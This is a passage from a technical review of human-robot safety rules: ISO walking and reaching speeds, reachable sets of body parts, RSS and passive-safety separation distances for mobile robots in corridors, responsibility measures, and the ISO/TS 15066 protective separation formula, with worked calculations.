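| Reaching | Length of the person's arm to the wrist, plus 0.205 m for the hand | Pereira and Althoff | Hand length from British body measurements |
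| Leaning | No separate value; a limit on shoulder speed has to cover it | Pereira and Althoff | Same 38 adults |
| Reaction time | Limit required, no number | IEEE | Road scenarios |
| Change of heading | Limit required, no number | IEEE | Road scenarios |
| Falling | Excluded | ISO 13855 | Machinery |
| Children | Excluded below age 14 | ISO 13855 | Machinery |

The ISO walking speed of 1.6 m/s is closer to an average than to a maximum. At one crosswalk, the average pedestrian walked faster than that. The laboratory study with an average of 1.5 m/s had a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, so if speeds follow a bell curve, about three in ten people exceed the ISO speed without running.

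The current standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), excludes running, jumping and falling. It describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and notes that other kinds of approach can be faster. That experience is good evidence that the complete formula, including its added margins, works around industrial machines, but weaker evidence that it would work in a hospital corridor where a nurse may run to an emergency.

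A robot that assumed people might move at the highest speed on record could hardly move indoors. The presentation also lists 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, roughly the peak speed of the world's fastest sprinters. A person running that fast would cover 8.7 metres in the 0.7 seconds that the example robot needs to stop, compared with 3.2 metres at 4.6 m/s and 1.1 metres at the ISO walking speed.

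The table gives no values for reaction time or change of heading, but a robot may not need them. Traffic rules assume that people will react and hold their course. ISO 13855 instead assumes that a person takes the shortest path to the hazard at full approach speed. A robot maker who follows this method avoids two uncertain measurements but needs a larger separation distance.

Falls do need a numerical estimate, since an unsteady patient may fall toward a robot. A rough estimate treats a person of height *L* = 1.7 metres as a rigid rod that topples about the feet. At a tilt of *θ*, the head moves at √(3*gL*(1 − cos *θ*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The horizontal part of this speed peaks at about 2.7 m/s, well above both ISO speeds, and the head lands 1.7 metres from the feet at about 7 m/s. Real people buckle, step or grab at something, so these figures are only a first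 guess to check against recorded falls.

The table doesn't cover children. ISO 13855 applies to people aged 14 and over, and the people in the Munich recordings were between 18 and 49. Delivery robots encounter six-year-olds on sidewalks every day. Adult limits might well cover a six-year-old's movements, but we can't confirm that from these sources.

### Bounds on where each body part can be

Engineers can assume a single walking speed for people if the robot only has to keep its distance from the whole person. For a robot arm that works beside someone, they need to know where that person's hand, elbow and shoulder could be by the time the arm stops. They calculate a reachable set for each body part, which contains every position the part could occupy within a given time under stated limits on its motion.

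Pereira and Althoff use three simple models of the human arm. Each starts from the measured position of a joint and asks how far the joint could get in a time *t*:

- The acceleration model also uses the joint's current velocity. It predicts where the joint would be if it carried on unchanged, then draws a sphere of radius ½*at*² around that point, where *a* is the greatest acceleration.
- The velocity model ignores the current motion and draws a sphere of radius *vt* around the present position, where *v* is the greatest speed.
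- The position model draws a sphere around the shoulder with the length of the outstretched arm as its radius, and enlarges it as the shoulder moves.

Each sphere also grows by a margin for measurement error, estimated at 1 centimetre for position and 0.1 m/s for velocity. In the first two models, capsules around the joints then enclose the upper arm and forearm, and a sphere encloses the hand.

The limits have to hold for people who move unexpectedly, for instance by jerking a hand away from something sharp. The researchers therefore asked 12 women and 26 men to punch forward and sweep their arms sideways as fast as possible while cameras tracked markers on their arms. They used the highest recorded speeds and accelerations as the limits.

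They tested the models on motion-capture recordings of different people from a public Carnegie Mellon University collection. In this test, called conformance checking, a program computed the reachable set a few hundredths of a second ahead at every moment of every recording, then checked whether the arm was inside it at that later time. A movement passed only if the arm was inside the set at every check.

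All three models passed the test on all 90 movements that resembled work at a bench, such as carrying a suitcase or banging on something. The velocity and position models also passed on 61 movements from dance and sport. The acceleration model failed on 1 of 32 basketball movements and 4 of 13 other sports movements, probably because those athletes accelerated harder than anyone in the original experiment.

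These failures matter because the robot may move if any one of the three models shows that its path is clear. This shortcut is valid only if every model encloses all possible motion. When the acceleration model misses a fast arm, it can wrongly show a clear path, and the larger sets from the other two models then do not stop the robot.

A designer cannot simply drop the acceleration model either, because it gives the smallest sets over short times. Between 8 and 17 milliseconds ahead, its sets average 0.08 m³, compared with 0.44 m³ for the velocity model and 2.05 m³ for the position model. Between 58 and 67 milliseconds ahead, the averages are 2.23, 7.98 and 3.17 m³, in the same order. The report does not list the speed limits, but for the velocity model's set to cover almost 8 m³ within 67 milliseconds, the model must allow a person's joints to move at something like 10 m/s. That is about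 five times the ISO arm speed, which describes ordinary reaching rather than punching.

The test covered at most the next 67 milliseconds, while the example robot takes 700 milliseconds to stop. A hand moving at 10 m/s can cross the person's whole reach in about a tenth of a second. If a robot takes longer than that to stop, the useful limits to assume are the person's arm length and shoulder speed, and a more detailed model of the hand adds little.

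No number of recordings can prove that an assumed limit on human movement is high enough, because the next one may exceed it. For the elbow, Pereira and Althoff compare their maximum accelerations of 676 and 524 rad/s² with an earlier camera study by Amis and colleagues, and conclude that the two agree well. Yet Amis and colleagues measured average maxima of 780 and 800 rad/s², and one movement reached 1,200 rad/s², though it hurt the person who made it. A limit meant to cover everyone should be at least as high as those averages.

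Engineers can search for extreme movements instead of waiting for them to turn up in recordings. Stark, Pereira and Althoff (2018), in *Reachset conformance testing of human arms with a biomechanical model*, used a detailed simulation of the body and an algorithm to search its possible movements for any that would fall outside the predicted set. This covers movements that nobody thought to record, provided that the simulated muscles are realistic.

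### Learned bounds on human motion

Speed limits produce large sets because they allow a person to move in any direction at any moment. A network trained on recordings can predict the likely motion and draw a smaller region around it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this with camera images. Its network takes two seconds of a person's past poses, predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, and estimates its own uncertainty.

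They turn that estimate into a bound with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Using recordings that the network has not trained on, they divide each prediction error by the network's estimated uncertainty. They then find the value *α* that 99.99 percent of these ratios stay below. For a new prediction with estimated uncertainty *σ*, the joint should lie within a sphere of radius *ασ*. The method works for any network, however poor its estimates are, but only if the new motion comes from the same source as the calibration data.

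Thumm and colleagues compared these learned spheres with speed-based spheres, which start at the last estimated pose and grow at 2.0 m/s, the ISO arm speed. The learned spheres had a median volume of 0.090 m³, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 m³ of the speed-based spheres. They missed the true joint position in 0.016 percent of cases, compared with 0.0005 percent for the speed-based spheres. Without the calibration step, the network's spheres had a median volume of 0.011 m³ and missed in 0.68 percent of cases.

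Thumm and colleagues removed all test data in which someone moved faster than 2.0 m/s, because ISO 13855 assumes that this does not happen. The figure for the speed limit therefore does not show that people rarely exceed that speed. The remaining misses reflect errors in locating the person from the camera images, the kind of error that IEEE 2846 leaves out.

The learned spheres missed slightly more often than the 0.01 percent calibration target, possibly because the calibration data came from half of one person's recordings, while all the test data came from another person. Neighboring samples also overlap almost entirely, so thousands of samples may contain only a few dozen distinct movements. To rely on such a bound, a factory would need recordings of many workers doing the actual job, including the rare moments when someone stumbles or snatches a hand away.

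A stricter version used a single *α* large enough to cover all 13 joints over the whole prediction at once. It missed 0.0001 percent of the time, and its median volume was 0.413 m³, smaller than the speed limit's. But in the worst 5 percent of cases its volume exceeded 6.3 m³, about twice the speed limit's figure. A robot using this version would usually have more room to work than under the speed limit, but would occasionally have to stop when the speed limit would have let it continue.

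### Foreseeable behavior and foreseeable misuse

RSS and machinery safety both depend on what is reasonably foreseeable. In RSS, this limits what the car must handle, such as how fast a hidden road user might be moving, while in machinery safety it extends the maker's duty beyond the machine's intended use.

ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment for machinery, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behavior. Its examples include carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, and taking the easiest way to get a job done. The maker must try to remove such risks first through the design and then through safeguards, and may use warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains.

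In European law, the present Machinery Directive contains the same duty, and the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, retains it. A workshop abstract published by UCLA describes the regulation as in force but not yet fully applicable. According to its corrected text, the regulation generally applies from January 20, 2027.

Driving-safety rules and machine-safety standards differ mainly in whom the designer may rely on, and less in which behavior they treat as foreseeable. IEEE 2846 includes people who break traffic rules, and ISO 12100 does not require a maker to plan for every bizarre act. But RSS gives duties to everyone on the road, so a car's designer may rely on other drivers to do their part. A machine maker can't complete a risk assessment by assuming that workers will watch out for the machine.

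Suppose the example robot and a worker are moving toward each other, the robot at 1 m/s and the worker at 1.6 m/s. A rule modelled on traffic could require both to stop. If the worker takes one second to react, the value Crisafulli and colleagues used for a human driver, and then needs 0.3 metres to halt, the worker covers 1.9 metres. The robot covers 0.45 metres, so they don't collide if they start at least 2.35 metres apart.

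If the worker is reading a phone and keeps walking, no starting distance can prevent contact, because the worker will eventually walk into the stationary robot. The rule can guarantee at most that the robot has stopped by then. This weaker guarantee requires a shorter distance, and 1.57 metres is enough.

This weaker guarantee means the robot must also be harmless to walk into, so it cannot carry a blade or a hot pan at the front, and it must not tip over when bumped. It also needs a restart rule that does not depend on the worker stepping aside. If the worker stops to finish a message with one hand on the robot's lid, the robot has to wait or find another way around.

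The maker must also expect people to work around the safeguards. ISO 13855 requires designers to consider whether someone could reach over, under, through or around them. If a robot arm stops whenever a scanner near the floor detects legs, a worker in a hurry may learn to lean in from outside the scanned area. That worker is at fault under a traffic rule, but ISO 12100 requires the designer to deal with the shortcut because it is predictable.

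Some assumptions are more reliable than others when a worker is careless. Arm length is a physical limit that inattention doesn't change. The ISO walking speed is an assumption about behavior, since most people can run. A manufacturer who uses it has to account for running separately wherever running is predictable.

One option is to slow the robot down in such places. If a person might run at 4.6 m/s, the robot in the example would need 3.67 metres to stop in time at full speed. At 0.3 m/s it would stop in 0.35 seconds and need only about 1.7 metres, close to what it needs at full speed for someone walking. By slowing to 0.3 m/s before a doorway, the robot could therefore allow for someone running out while keeping nearly the same distance as for a walker.

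## Writing the rule for a mobile robot among pedestrians

A delivery robot in a corridor has no lane to follow, and the people around it can turn at any moment. RSS includes definitions for pedestrians and for places without lanes, so a robot maker can start from those. Robotics researchers had already proved a different rule, which requires only that the robot has stopped before anyone touches it. The two approaches make the robot behave quite differently in a narrow space.

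### The safe distance without lanes

On a road, RSS measures each car's position along and across its lane. For parking lots, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead compare trajectories, which give a car's position at every future moment. They define two sets of trajectories for each car. The braking set contains every trajectory the car could follow if it moves within its normal limits during the response time and then brakes at the guaranteed rate or harder. The "continue forward" set contains every trajectory it could follow if it stays within its normal limits throughout, whether it speeds up or slows down.

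Two trajectories do not collide if either of these conditions holds:

- The cars stay more than a small distance *ε* apart until both have stopped.
- The cars stay that far apart until the first one stops, and the second is then heading away from it, to within a set angle *θ*.

Two sets do not collide if no trajectory in one collides with any trajectory in the other.

The distance between two cars is safe if they would stay apart when both brake. It is also safe if they would stay apart when car A brakes and car B continues, but would collide if B braked and A continued. A is then in effect the car behind, even though no lane defines "behind". If the distance later becomes unsafe, A must brake and B continues. If neither car is behind the other in this sense, both must brake. If both have stopped and are still too close, each may move only away from the other.

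The sets depend on how a car steers. A car that holds its steering wheel and speed constant moves in a circle, so RSS limits how quickly its heading and the curvature of its path can change during the response time, then assumes it stays on its circle. This suits a robot that steers like a car, but many indoor robots can turn on the spot, where the curvature has no upper limit, so they would need a different bound. RSS uses a simpler model for pedestrians, who can change heading at a limited rate during the response time and then walk in a straight line. A person who is standing still might set off in any direction.

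Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues check that this version keeps two properties their induction relies on. The first is that a car can bound where others will be in an emergency. The second is that the car's response does not depend on which neighbor caused the danger, so two threats cannot require opposite movements. None of the machine-checked RSS proofs described earlier covers pedestrians or places without lanes.

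### Distances for people who stand, walk or run

When two road users move toward each other, RSS adds their stopping distances. It calculates each of them as it does for the rear car in a lane, with the same symbols:

*s* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*).

The paper's example pedestrian has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². A person standing still could cover 0.25 metres during the response time, reach 1 m/s, and need another 0.25 metres to stop, which gives the paper's total of 0.5 metres. A car must therefore be able to stop or pass without coming within half a metre of the person.

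The paper's figure for a runner does not follow from the same parameters. It gives someone running at 10 km/h (2.78 m/s) a distance of "roughly 15m". Under those parameters, the runner covers 1.64 metres during the response time while accelerating to 3.78 m/s, then needs 3.57 metres to stop, for a total of about 5.2 metres. A distance of 15 metres would require an initial speed of about 21 km/h, or braking at only 0.53 m/s².

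The difference affects who is responsible for a collision. In the paper's example, the runner is responsible if the car entered their path farther ahead than this distance and they failed to stop. If a car enters 10 metres ahead of the runner, the car is responsible under the published figure, but the runner is responsible under the recalculated one. A robot maker should recompute the distance instead of copying the published figure.

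Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 m/s, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 1.5 m/s². If it accelerates at the maximum rate during the response time, it covers 0.31 metres and reaches 1.6 m/s. It then takes another 0.85 metres to stop, so its part of the safe distance is 1.16 metres.

For a standing person, the safe distance is 1.16 + 0.5 = 1.66 metres. With the paper's parameters, a person walking toward the robot at 1.4 m/s has a stopping distance of 2.39 metres, so the safe distance rises to 1.16 + 2.39 = 3.55 metres.

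*FRESHR-GSI* derives a similar distance from studies of personal space. Its index gives a score of 0 if the robot cannot stop before coming within 0.46 metres of a person, the zone people reserve for intimate contact. The score rises to 1 if the robot can stop at least 3.7 metres away. For the same head-on meeting, the index uses the combined speed of 2.9 m/s, so the robot needs about 3.26 metres to score above 0. The index is for comparing how robots behave, and there is no proof that a high-scoring robot will avoid a collision.

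### What a narrow corridor changes

A corridor 2 metres wide leaves little room for these distances. A robot 0.6 metres wide can pass a person 0.5 metres wide who stands against one wall, because the half-metre around the person leaves a strip 1 metre wide. If the person stands in the middle, only 0.25 metres remain on each side, and the robot has to wait.

A walking person is a bigger problem because, even if the person and the robot keep to opposite walls, they pass only 0.9 metres apart. The person's possible stopping paths spread out in a triangle 2.39 metres long, and a turn of 22 degrees is enough for one of these paths to reach the robot. People can easily turn that far in half a second. The robot therefore has to start braking about 3.5 metres away and stand still until the person has gone by.

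Each such meeting delays a metre-long robot by a little over 3 seconds, even when the person keeps walking at a steady pace. Almost half of that delay comes from the robot's gentle acceleration, because it takes 3 seconds to return to full speed and covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in that time. In a busy corridor, it would rarely reach full speed.

The hospital could paint a line down the middle and treat the corridor as a two-lane road, so that the sideways rule applies. If the same limits hold for sideways movement, the person could drift at most 0.5 metres before stopping the drift, and the robot about 1 centimetre. The 0.9-metre gap covers both, so they could pass at full speed. But people can still cross the line, so the rule would depend on the assumption that they keep to their side, and someone who is late for an appointment may not.

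### Stopping before contact

A robot maker can avoid relying on the person to stop by using passive safety, which requires only that the robot is at rest if a collision occurs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that a broad class of controllers has this property. The proof uses KeYmaera, the predecessor of the KeYmaera X prover that Strauss and Mitsch later applied to RSS.

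The robot may accelerate only if the gap to every person is larger than

*d* = *s* + *V*(*ρ* + (*v* + *aρ*)/*b*),

where *s* is the robot's own stopping distance from the formula above, *V* is the highest speed a person might reach, and *ρ* is now the longest time between two decisions by the controller. The bracket is the time that the robot takes to stop. The example robot needs 1.16 metres and 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.77 metres in that time, so the gap must be at least 2.94 metres. ISO 13855 uses the same reasoning when it multiplies an approach speed by the time until the machine is safe.

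The proof resembles the RSS induction. While the robot is moving, the gap always stays larger than

*v*²/(2*b*) + *Vv*/*b*,

which is enough for the robot to stop before the person can arrive. At each decision, the controller checks whether this would still hold at the next decision if the robot accelerated. If it would not, the robot brakes, and the earlier check has already shown that braking is safe.

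The proof needs fewer assumptions about people than RSS does. A person may change speed and direction instantly at any time, as long as they never exceed *V*, and they need not react to the robot. Under the model, the controller's check can apply to any person, so the result covers everyone nearby, not just the closest person.

The assumptions about the robot are stricter. It starts at rest, its brakes deliver at least *b*, and its controller takes at most *ρ* to decide. The main model covers forward motion along circular arcs. Mitsch and colleagues also proved the result for spirals and for turning on the spot, a case the RSS model of curvature does not handle. In further proofs, they allowed for bounded errors in measured position and speed, and for brakes and motors that do not respond exactly as commanded.

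All these limits are symbols in the proof, so the proof holds for any values an engineer chooses. But if the engineer sets *V* to 1.4 m/s and someone runs at 4 m/s, the robot may still be moving when they collide.

The guarantee is also weak in one respect, because a passively safe robot can "go kamikaze", as Mitsch and colleagues put it, by stopping where a collision has become unavoidable. A robot that rolls out of a side room and stops half a metre in front of a nurse pushing a trolley has met the requirement, even though the nurse will still hit it.

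Passive friendly safety, a notion that Mitsch and colleagues take from earlier work by Maček and colleagues, addresses this. The robot must stop early enough to leave the other person time to avoid the collision as well. The extra distance is

*τV* + *V*²/(2*b*ₒ),

where *τ* is the person's longest reaction time and *b*ₒ is the braking they can manage. With the RSS pedestrian values of 0.5 seconds and 2 m/s², this adds 1.19 metres and raises the gap to 4.13 metres.

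The machine-checked theorem states that once the robot has stopped, the person has at least one way to stop without touching it, though the person may not take it. Passive safety, by contrast, holds whatever the person does within the speed limit.

| Rule | Worst case for the person's movement | Gap needed by a robot at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, person standing | Sets off toward the robot, then stops | 1.66 m |
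| RSS, person walking toward the robot | Speeds up for 0.5 seconds, then stops | 3.55 m |
| Passive safety | Keeps walking at 1.4 m/s | 2.94 m |
| Passive friendly safety | Keeps walking until the robot has stopped, then takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes | 4.13 m |

The friendly version needs more room than RSS because the person starts to react only after the robot has stopped. In RSS, both start to react when the distance becomes unsafe.

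As with cars, the required gap is smaller if the controller uses the robot's actual acceleration instead of the maximum. A robot that holds a steady 1.5 m/s needs 2.73 metres rather than 2.94 for passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues proved this version too.

### Passing someone under passive safety

In the simplest passive safety proof, the robot must brake whenever anyone is inside a square around it. If the square extends 2.94 metres to each side of the robot, nobody in a 2-metre-wide corridor can pass outside it, so the robot must brake for every person within 2.94 metres along the corridor, including those who are about to pass safely.

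Another proof uses the distance from the person to the robot's future path. The robot may proceed if it can stop before the person could reach that path. In the corridor, this condition lets the robot keep moving as the two pass. At a steady 0.65 m/s, the robot can stop in 0.63 seconds, during which the person covers 0.89 metres, slightly less than the 0.9-metre gap between them.

RSS without lanes would have required the robot to stop, because the person's stopping path could still reach it. Passive safety allows for the possibility that the person might walk into the robot, as long as the robot has stopped by then, which lets the robot move more freely. The friendly version does not allow this pass, because the extra 1.19 metres alone is more than the gap.

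Passive safety can also make a robot stop for someone behind it, even if it is driving away from them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for the area its sensors cover. Anyone who approaches from outside this area is responsible for avoiding the robot until they come into view. The robot must always be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its current path.

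This limits how sharply a robot with a narrow view can turn. On a curve of radius *r*, a robot with a field of view *γ* radians wide travels *γr* before it leaves the area it saw at the start. The example robot needs 1.16 metres to stop, so with a 90-degree camera it could not turn at 1.5 m/s on a radius smaller than 0.74 metres.

Mitsch and colleagues recommend this notion for structured places, such as street lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is going and what its sensors cover. A pedestrian often cannot tell which way a small wheeled robot's sensors point, and a blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there. The maker of a robot with only a front-facing camera therefore has a weak reason to hold people behind it responsible.

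### Who has to give way

Passive safety does not settle who goes first. Two robots that follow it will never collide, but they may stop face to face in a corridor and stay there.

In RSS, priority depends on the place. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and cars must yield. On a faster road with a sidewalk, a driver may assume that nobody on the sidewalk will suddenly run into the road. At a crossing with signals, the lights determine who has priority. But if a person without priority steps out far enough away for the car to stop, the car must let them cross, because a driver may not take the right of way when others don't give it.

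An indoor robot has few of these cues. People's expectations also vary from place to place. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) give the example of a supermarket in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. It is normal for a shopper to stand still and look at the shelves, but not for a driver to stop in a fast lane.

The simplest choice is to give people priority everywhere, as the rule for residential streets does. This would also fit a sidewalk law that requires delivery robots to yield to pedestrians. Such a law settles who goes first, but an engineer would still need to know how far away the robot must begin to brake, and whether stopping directly in front of a wheelchair counts as yielding. Passive friendly safety offers one answer to the second question, since it requires the robot to leave the other person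 room to stop.

Under RSS, people still have duties even when they have priority. The safe distance of 3.55 metres includes 2.39 metres in which the walking person is supposed to stop. If a pedestrian has no duty toward the robot, the designer cannot assume that the person will stop and can guarantee at most passive safety, as with the worker who keeps walking while reading a phone.

Responsibility is then easier to assign. If the robot was moving when it touched someone, the maker has to explain whether the robot broke its rule or the person exceeded the assumed speed. If the robot was standing still, the remaining questions are whether it stopped somewhere reasonable and was harmless to walk into.

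A designer can still use passive friendly safety when pedestrians have no duty to stop, because it depends on what people are able to do. A pedestrian may be able to stop within 1.19 metres, and a robot that leaves this much space gives attentive people a chance to avoid a collision. The robot will be at rest if an inattentive person walks into it.

### Learning and measuring responsibility

Another approach is to learn how people share the work of avoiding each other. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with control barrier functions. A control barrier function gives each state a score that is positive or zero inside a chosen safe region, and limits how quickly a robot's actions may reduce that score. When two drivers approach each other, both affect the score. The method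 learns from driving data how much each driver should do to keep the score from falling too fast, depending on the scene.

The method is meant to avoid the excessive caution that comes from assuming the worst about everyone. If drivers on a main road usually hold their speed and merging drivers adjust, a robot car can learn to expect this. Cosner and colleagues tested the method on real driving data and present it as a tool for control and for analyzing unsafe driving afterward.

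George and colleagues dispute the second use. They argue that such a model describes who usually makes room, not what caused a particular outcome, so it cannot assign responsibility for a past interaction. On sidewalks, people may step aside for a delivery robot because it is unfamiliar or they do not trust it. A model trained on recordings of this behavior could then assign pedestrians the responsibility for stepping aside.

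The alternative that George and colleagues propose measures how much one agent restricts another's options. An agent here is anyone or anything that moves, whether a person or a robot. They first work out which accelerations, in which directions, would let a pedestrian avoid a collision over a short period. They then compare the size of that set when the robot does what it actually did, *A*, with its size when the robot does what people would normally expect of it, *N*. The robot's score is

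(*N* − *A*)/*N*,

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and they limit the result to values between −1 and 1. A positive score means that the robot took options away, which they call being assertive. A negative score means that it gave the person more options, which they call being courteous.

In one example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to make room. Each is expected to keep its speed and direction. The robot removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's options, so its score is 0.3. The pedestrian gives the robot 10 percent more options by slowing down, so the pedestrian's score is −0.1. A close pass can therefore receive a score even if nobody is hurt.

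The same behavior scores higher when there are walls, because a person in a corridor has fewer options and losing each one matters more. A pedestrian might likewise be more bothered by a robot that takes half of a narrow passage than by one that takes half a metre of a wide hall.

By this measure, braking can be less considerate than accelerating. When two agents' paths crossed, one that slowed down was assertive toward the other, scoring 0.1, because it blocked the way for longer. When it accelerated, it scored −0.2 because it cleared the crossing sooner. RSS requires at least one road user to brake in most dangerous situations, and it does not take this benefit of accelerating into account.

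George and colleagues object that RSS does not explicitly account for causation, which matters when a court assigns responsibility. Their related objection is that RSS makes an agent responsible for a collision if it departed from its proper response, even if the departure helped someone else. They suggest using the RSS response as the expected behavior and scoring each departure by its effect on others.

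These objections, like the earlier one about two drivers who share the blame, count more against using RSS in court than against using it to design a careful robot. The RSS proof depends on limits that everyone can rely on in advance. If a robot may accelerate through a crossing whenever it calculates that this would help, a person nearby no longer knows that it will brake.

One problem with the measure is that its result depends on what counts as expected behavior. In one example, a walker meets two others head-on and slows down without changing direction. This is courteous to both if people normally hold their course, but courteous to one and assertive toward the other if everyone normally moves to the left.

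It can also miss shared responsibility. Suppose two robots drive at a stationary person from opposite sides and leave no escape. Each robot scores zero, because even if it had behaved as expected, the other would still have hit the person. George and colleagues acknowledge this case and recommend measures of group responsibility for it. They also say the calculation is too slow for real-time use, so for now it is better suited to reviewing incidents than to steering a robot.

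### The robot that freezes

A robot that treats everywhere a person might go as occupied can run out of places to move. It then stops in the crowd and stays there, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

A rough calculation shows when this would happen under passive safety. Suppose people are scattered at random over a hall, one for every 10 square metres, and the robot is small enough to treat as a point. At 1.5 m/s it needs a clear radius of 2.94 metres, and the chance that nobody is inside that circle is about 7 percent. At 0.3 m/s it needs only 0.78 metres, and the chance rises to 83 percent, so the robot can keep moving if it slows down. In a crowd ten times denser, the chance at 0.3 m/s is about 15 percent, and the robot would spend most of its time waiting.

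Mitsch and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a robot can obey their safety rules and still reach its goal or get through an intersection. This rules out a common trick in safety proofs, where the robot is safe only because it never has to go anywhere. The proof does not guarantee progress through every crowd, since people who keep stepping in front of the robot can hold it up indefinitely.

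A robot steered by a potential field controller can get stuck, because each obstacle pushes it away with a calculated force and the forces from two sides can cancel out. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* by Farrell, Li and colleagues (2025) replaces this controller with control barrier functions learned from recordings. The robot predicts where each combination of speed and turning rate on a fixed list would take it, discards those that lead to unsafe states, and picks the one that best serves its goal from the rest.

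Farrell and colleagues report that several types of robot, tested among walking people, ran close to their top speed and kept a safe distance. They argue that the method avoids the deadlocks of potential fields because it intervenes only when necessary. It does remove the problem of cancelling forces, but if people block every route, every option except stopping may be unsafe, and the robot freezes anyway. The pedestrian training data came from two people walking for 30 minutes, so the tests give little evidence of how the method would perform in a crowded station.

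People get through a crowd partly because they expect others to make room. George and colleagues simulate eight agents, four of which cross each other's paths in a ring. If these four are too cautious, they gridlock. They get through when each takes some room from the agent ahead and gives room to the one on its right. A robot that never relies on others to adjust cannot take part in such an exchange.

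Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, let the robot rely on other people in a limited way. The designer specifies a few backup actions that a person can be expected to take to avoid an accident. They reject treating a person as an adversary, because the robot would then have to keep a very large distance or could not be safe at all. They also doubt that a model trained on human behavior is enough, since people on a street may act differently from people in a laboratory.

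For example, the robot's backup action might be to brake gradually without turning. The person's backup actions might include slowing down by at least a certain rate while steering in any direction. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The person always puts avoiding a collision first.
- The person allows for the possibility that the robot will take its backup action.
- If the person has no way to guarantee safety, they take one of their own backup actions.

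Otherwise the person may do anything. Inala and colleagues do not require the person to swerve, and they assume the person has a reasonable amount of time to brake.

A safety shield checks each action the robot's ordinary controller proposes. It computes every position the robot and the person could reach if, after that action, the robot brakes and the person takes any of the backup actions. If they stay apart in every case and both come to rest within a set number of steps, the robot may take the action. Otherwise it brakes. As in the RSS proof, the system starts from rest in a safe state and moves only to states from which stopping is still safe.

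In RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the proper response for each kind of situation, such as a lane change or a junction. Inala and colleagues consider this hard to do for robots in open-ended surroundings, and their approach requires the designer to specify only the backup actions. These must still suit the location, so the robot may need to pull over before it stops on a highway, and it should not stop in the middle of an intersection.

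At a crossing, this lets a robot go first if the other driver can keep them apart by slowing slightly. Otherwise, the robot waits. A robot designed to assume no cooperation would have to wait in both cases.

The effect on the corridor example depends on how quickly the person reacts. If someone walking at 1.4 m/s immediately begins to slow at 1 m/s², they stop within 0.98 metres. Adding the robot's 1.16 metres gives a gap of 2.14 metres, compared with 2.94 for passive safety. If they take half a second to react, they walk another 0.7 metres and the gap grows to 2.84 metres, which removes most of the advantage over passive safety. Inala and colleagues note that the set of backup actions can change over time, so a designer could include such a delay.

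They tested the shield in simulation, with both simulated drivers and real people steering by keyboard. It prevented accidents even when the robot's ordinary controller ignored the humans. However, people asked to steer around a robot on a screen are probably watching it, so the tests do not show how often a pedestrian looking at a phone would fail to slow down.

Inala and colleagues call their guarantee "safety modulo fault", but they stress that "fault" means only that the person's behavior fell outside the model, not that the person is to blame. The designer remains responsible for choosing backup actions that people will actually take. The guarantee therefore relies on a prediction about pedestrians and does not impose a duty on them. A robot maker can combine it with passive safety. When deciding whether to enter a gap, the robot can assume that people will slow down, while a second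 check ensures that it will have stopped before it touches anyone who does not. In a head-on meeting, that check again requires the 2.94 metres, so the combination gives the robot no extra room.

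## Writing the rule for a robot arm that must keep clear of a moving person

Factory robots already have a safe-distance rule, known in robot safety standards as speed and separation monitoring. It requires a robot to be at rest before a person can reach it, which is the same guarantee as passive safety. The standards have included a formula for it since 2016. The formula is simple for a single moving point, but an arm has several moving links, and a person's hands move faster than the rest of the body. Researchers have therefore developed ways to check the whole arm against the whole body before each small motion.

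### The protective separation distance

ISO published the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It defines the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as

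*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*,

where *Z* combines two separate allowances for measurement error. Suppose a person walks toward an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react (*T*ᵣ) and another 0.3 seconds to stop (*T*ₛ), braking at a constant rate.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
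| *S*ᵣ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| *S*ₛ | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| *C* | Distance a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| *Z* | Error in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| *S*ₚ | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person, who keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds. Himmelsbach and colleagues print this term without its brackets, as 1.6 · *T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ, which adds metres to seconds and gives 0.46 instead of 0.64.

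The intrusion distance *C* depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the ISO 13855 rule for a light curtain as *C* = 8(*d* − 14), where *d* is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. The 0.2 metres in the example corresponds to a *d* of 39 millimetres.

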